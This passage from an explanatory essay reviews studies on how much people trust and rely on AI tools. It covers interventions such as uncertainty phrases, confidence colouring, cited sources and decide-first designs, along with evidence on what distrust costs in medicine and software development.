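The finding may not apply to chatbots in everyday use. In one of the seven studies, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI product. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that people with more knowledge were clearly less likely to have used image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. For each standard deviation increase in knowledge, the odds of having used such a product were about a third lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the relationship was about a quarter as strong and could have been due to chance, though it became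 statistically significant when the reanalysis used the original study's control variables.

Gillespie and colleagues found the opposite, that people with more knowledge and training tended to trust AI more. The two results could both be true because the teams measured knowledge differently. Gillespie's team asked people how much they knew, while Tully's team tested them. A confident person may rate both her own knowledge and AI highly. The teams also measured different outcomes, trust in Gillespie's study and willingness to use AI in Tully's. Someone can trust ChatGPT's grammar and still not want it to write her wedding speech. To settle the question, researchers would have to test people's knowledge, ask the same people to rate it themselves, and measure both their trust in AI and their willingness to use it.

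Training may also change how people use AI more than how much they trust it. Lockey and Gillespie's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* links AI literacy and training to more critical engagement and fewer errors. But in the survey they worked on, employees with AI training were more likely both to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%) and to use it in inappropriate or complacent ways (63% against 46%), even after the researchers allowed for how often they used it. Training can apparently teach people to question AI while also making them confident enough to break the rules.

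### Experiments on catching wrong answers

Calibrated trust matches how reliable a tool is on the task at hand, so it requires people to accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones. A measure that only makes them more suspicious can leave them worse off. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a worker accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. After a warning, she accepts 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones. She now has to work out 14 more answers herself, of which the tool had 8 right and 6 wrong.

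If she gets half of those 14 right, she loses four correct answers and gains three, so she makes more mistakes than before the warning, even though she accepts far fewer wrong answers. If she gets 80% of them right, she loses 1.6 and gains 4.8, so she makes fewer mistakes. A warning therefore helps experts more than beginners, and researchers who count only the wrong answers people accept can mistake a harmful intervention for a useful one.

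**Showing uncertainty** has worked in some experiments. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. A vaguer phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance.

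Marking the doubtful part of an answer may work better than casting doubt on all of it. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Spatharioti, David Rothschild and colleagues asked people to compare cars using a language model. Participants often missed the model's mistakes, but they caught many more when the researchers coloured the figures according to the model's confidence. The colouring had little effect on the rest of their work. This method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but Kelly and colleagues found that most failures of recent models came without any expression of doubt.

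Citing sources also seems to help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied more on a model's answers when it gave an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. An explanation can make a false answer sound convincing. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, which readers can check.

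**Forcing people to think first** reduces over-reliance, but they dislike it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Both groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. If an employer adopted one of these designs, staff might turn to a less demanding tool at home.

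**Practice with feedback** can help some people and hurt others. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju gave people logic problems and a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. People who had overestimated themselves had been ignoring good advice from the AI, and the tutorial led them to rely on it more appropriately. But it could lead people who had underestimated themselves to rely on the AI less appropriately.

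Training without practice on the tool's failures may backfire. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On one task, designed so that GPT-4 would tend to mislead them, about 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short training session on using it. GPT-4 is old, but current models also fail unpredictably, and a course that only teaches people to write better prompts could still make them overconfident.

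*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared several measures in an experiment with 400 people. Adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertainty and withholding the direct answer all tended to reduce over-reliance, but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. People also rejected too many correct answers.

In five studies with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they made an answer much easier to check (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). In a difficult maze, for example, a marked route lets a person see at once whether the AI's exit is right. This suggests that employers should spend less on warnings and more on making checks quick, with automated tests for code or links to the exact passage behind each claim.

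### What distrust costs

People can also lose out by trusting AI too little. Storer and colleagues find developers' low trust concerning because some may be missing out on gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. The doctors with access would probably have done better if they had accepted more of its reasoning. Some of the gap may have come from their prompts rather than from distrust, because the researchers gave the model carefully written instructions when it worked alone.

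The problem extends beyond medicine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the person, as one would expect if people overrule good advice.

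Surveys suggest there is waste in offices too, though they cannot measure it. In Onrec's account, 20% of the British decision-makers surveyed redid some or all of a task by hand to verify AI's work, and 18% sometimes ignored the output entirely. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don't* (2026) reports another WalkMe survey, of 3,750 people, in which 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools and done a task manually in the past 30 days. WalkMe profits when companies worry about such waste. Doing a task by hand is also not wasteful if it takes five minutes and checking the AI's output would take ten.

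Storer and colleagues' main evidence that trust is beneficial is a link they found at Google between accepting an AI tool's suggestions and submitting more code changes. They controlled for seniority and type of work, which rules out some obvious alternative explanations, such as senior staff both accepting more suggestions and producing more.

Other explanations are possible. A developer on a routine project may get better suggestions and finish more changes because the work is easy. Higher output could also lead to more acceptance, since someone who writes more code sees more suggestions and has more chances to accept them. The researchers also controlled for the number of code changes, which is what they were trying to explain. They may have used the number from an earlier period, which would help separate the tool's effect from a developer's usual pace, but they do not say so. More changes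 are also not necessarily better, since DORA found that greater use of AI was associated with less stable software releases.

Randomised experiments give firmer support for part of the claim. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave a randomly selected group an AI coding assistant, which raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. In METR's early experiment, AI slowed down experts working on code they knew well, so the benefit depends on the developer and the task.

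These experiments randomised access to a tool, not trust in it. They show that developers who refuse to use AI at all may be giving up a good deal, but they don't show that developers who already use it would produce more by accepting more suggestions. To test that, a company could show a random half of its developers how often the tool had been right on code like theirs, which should raise trust if the record was good and lower it if the record was poor. The company could then compare how much each group produced and how many faults each let through.
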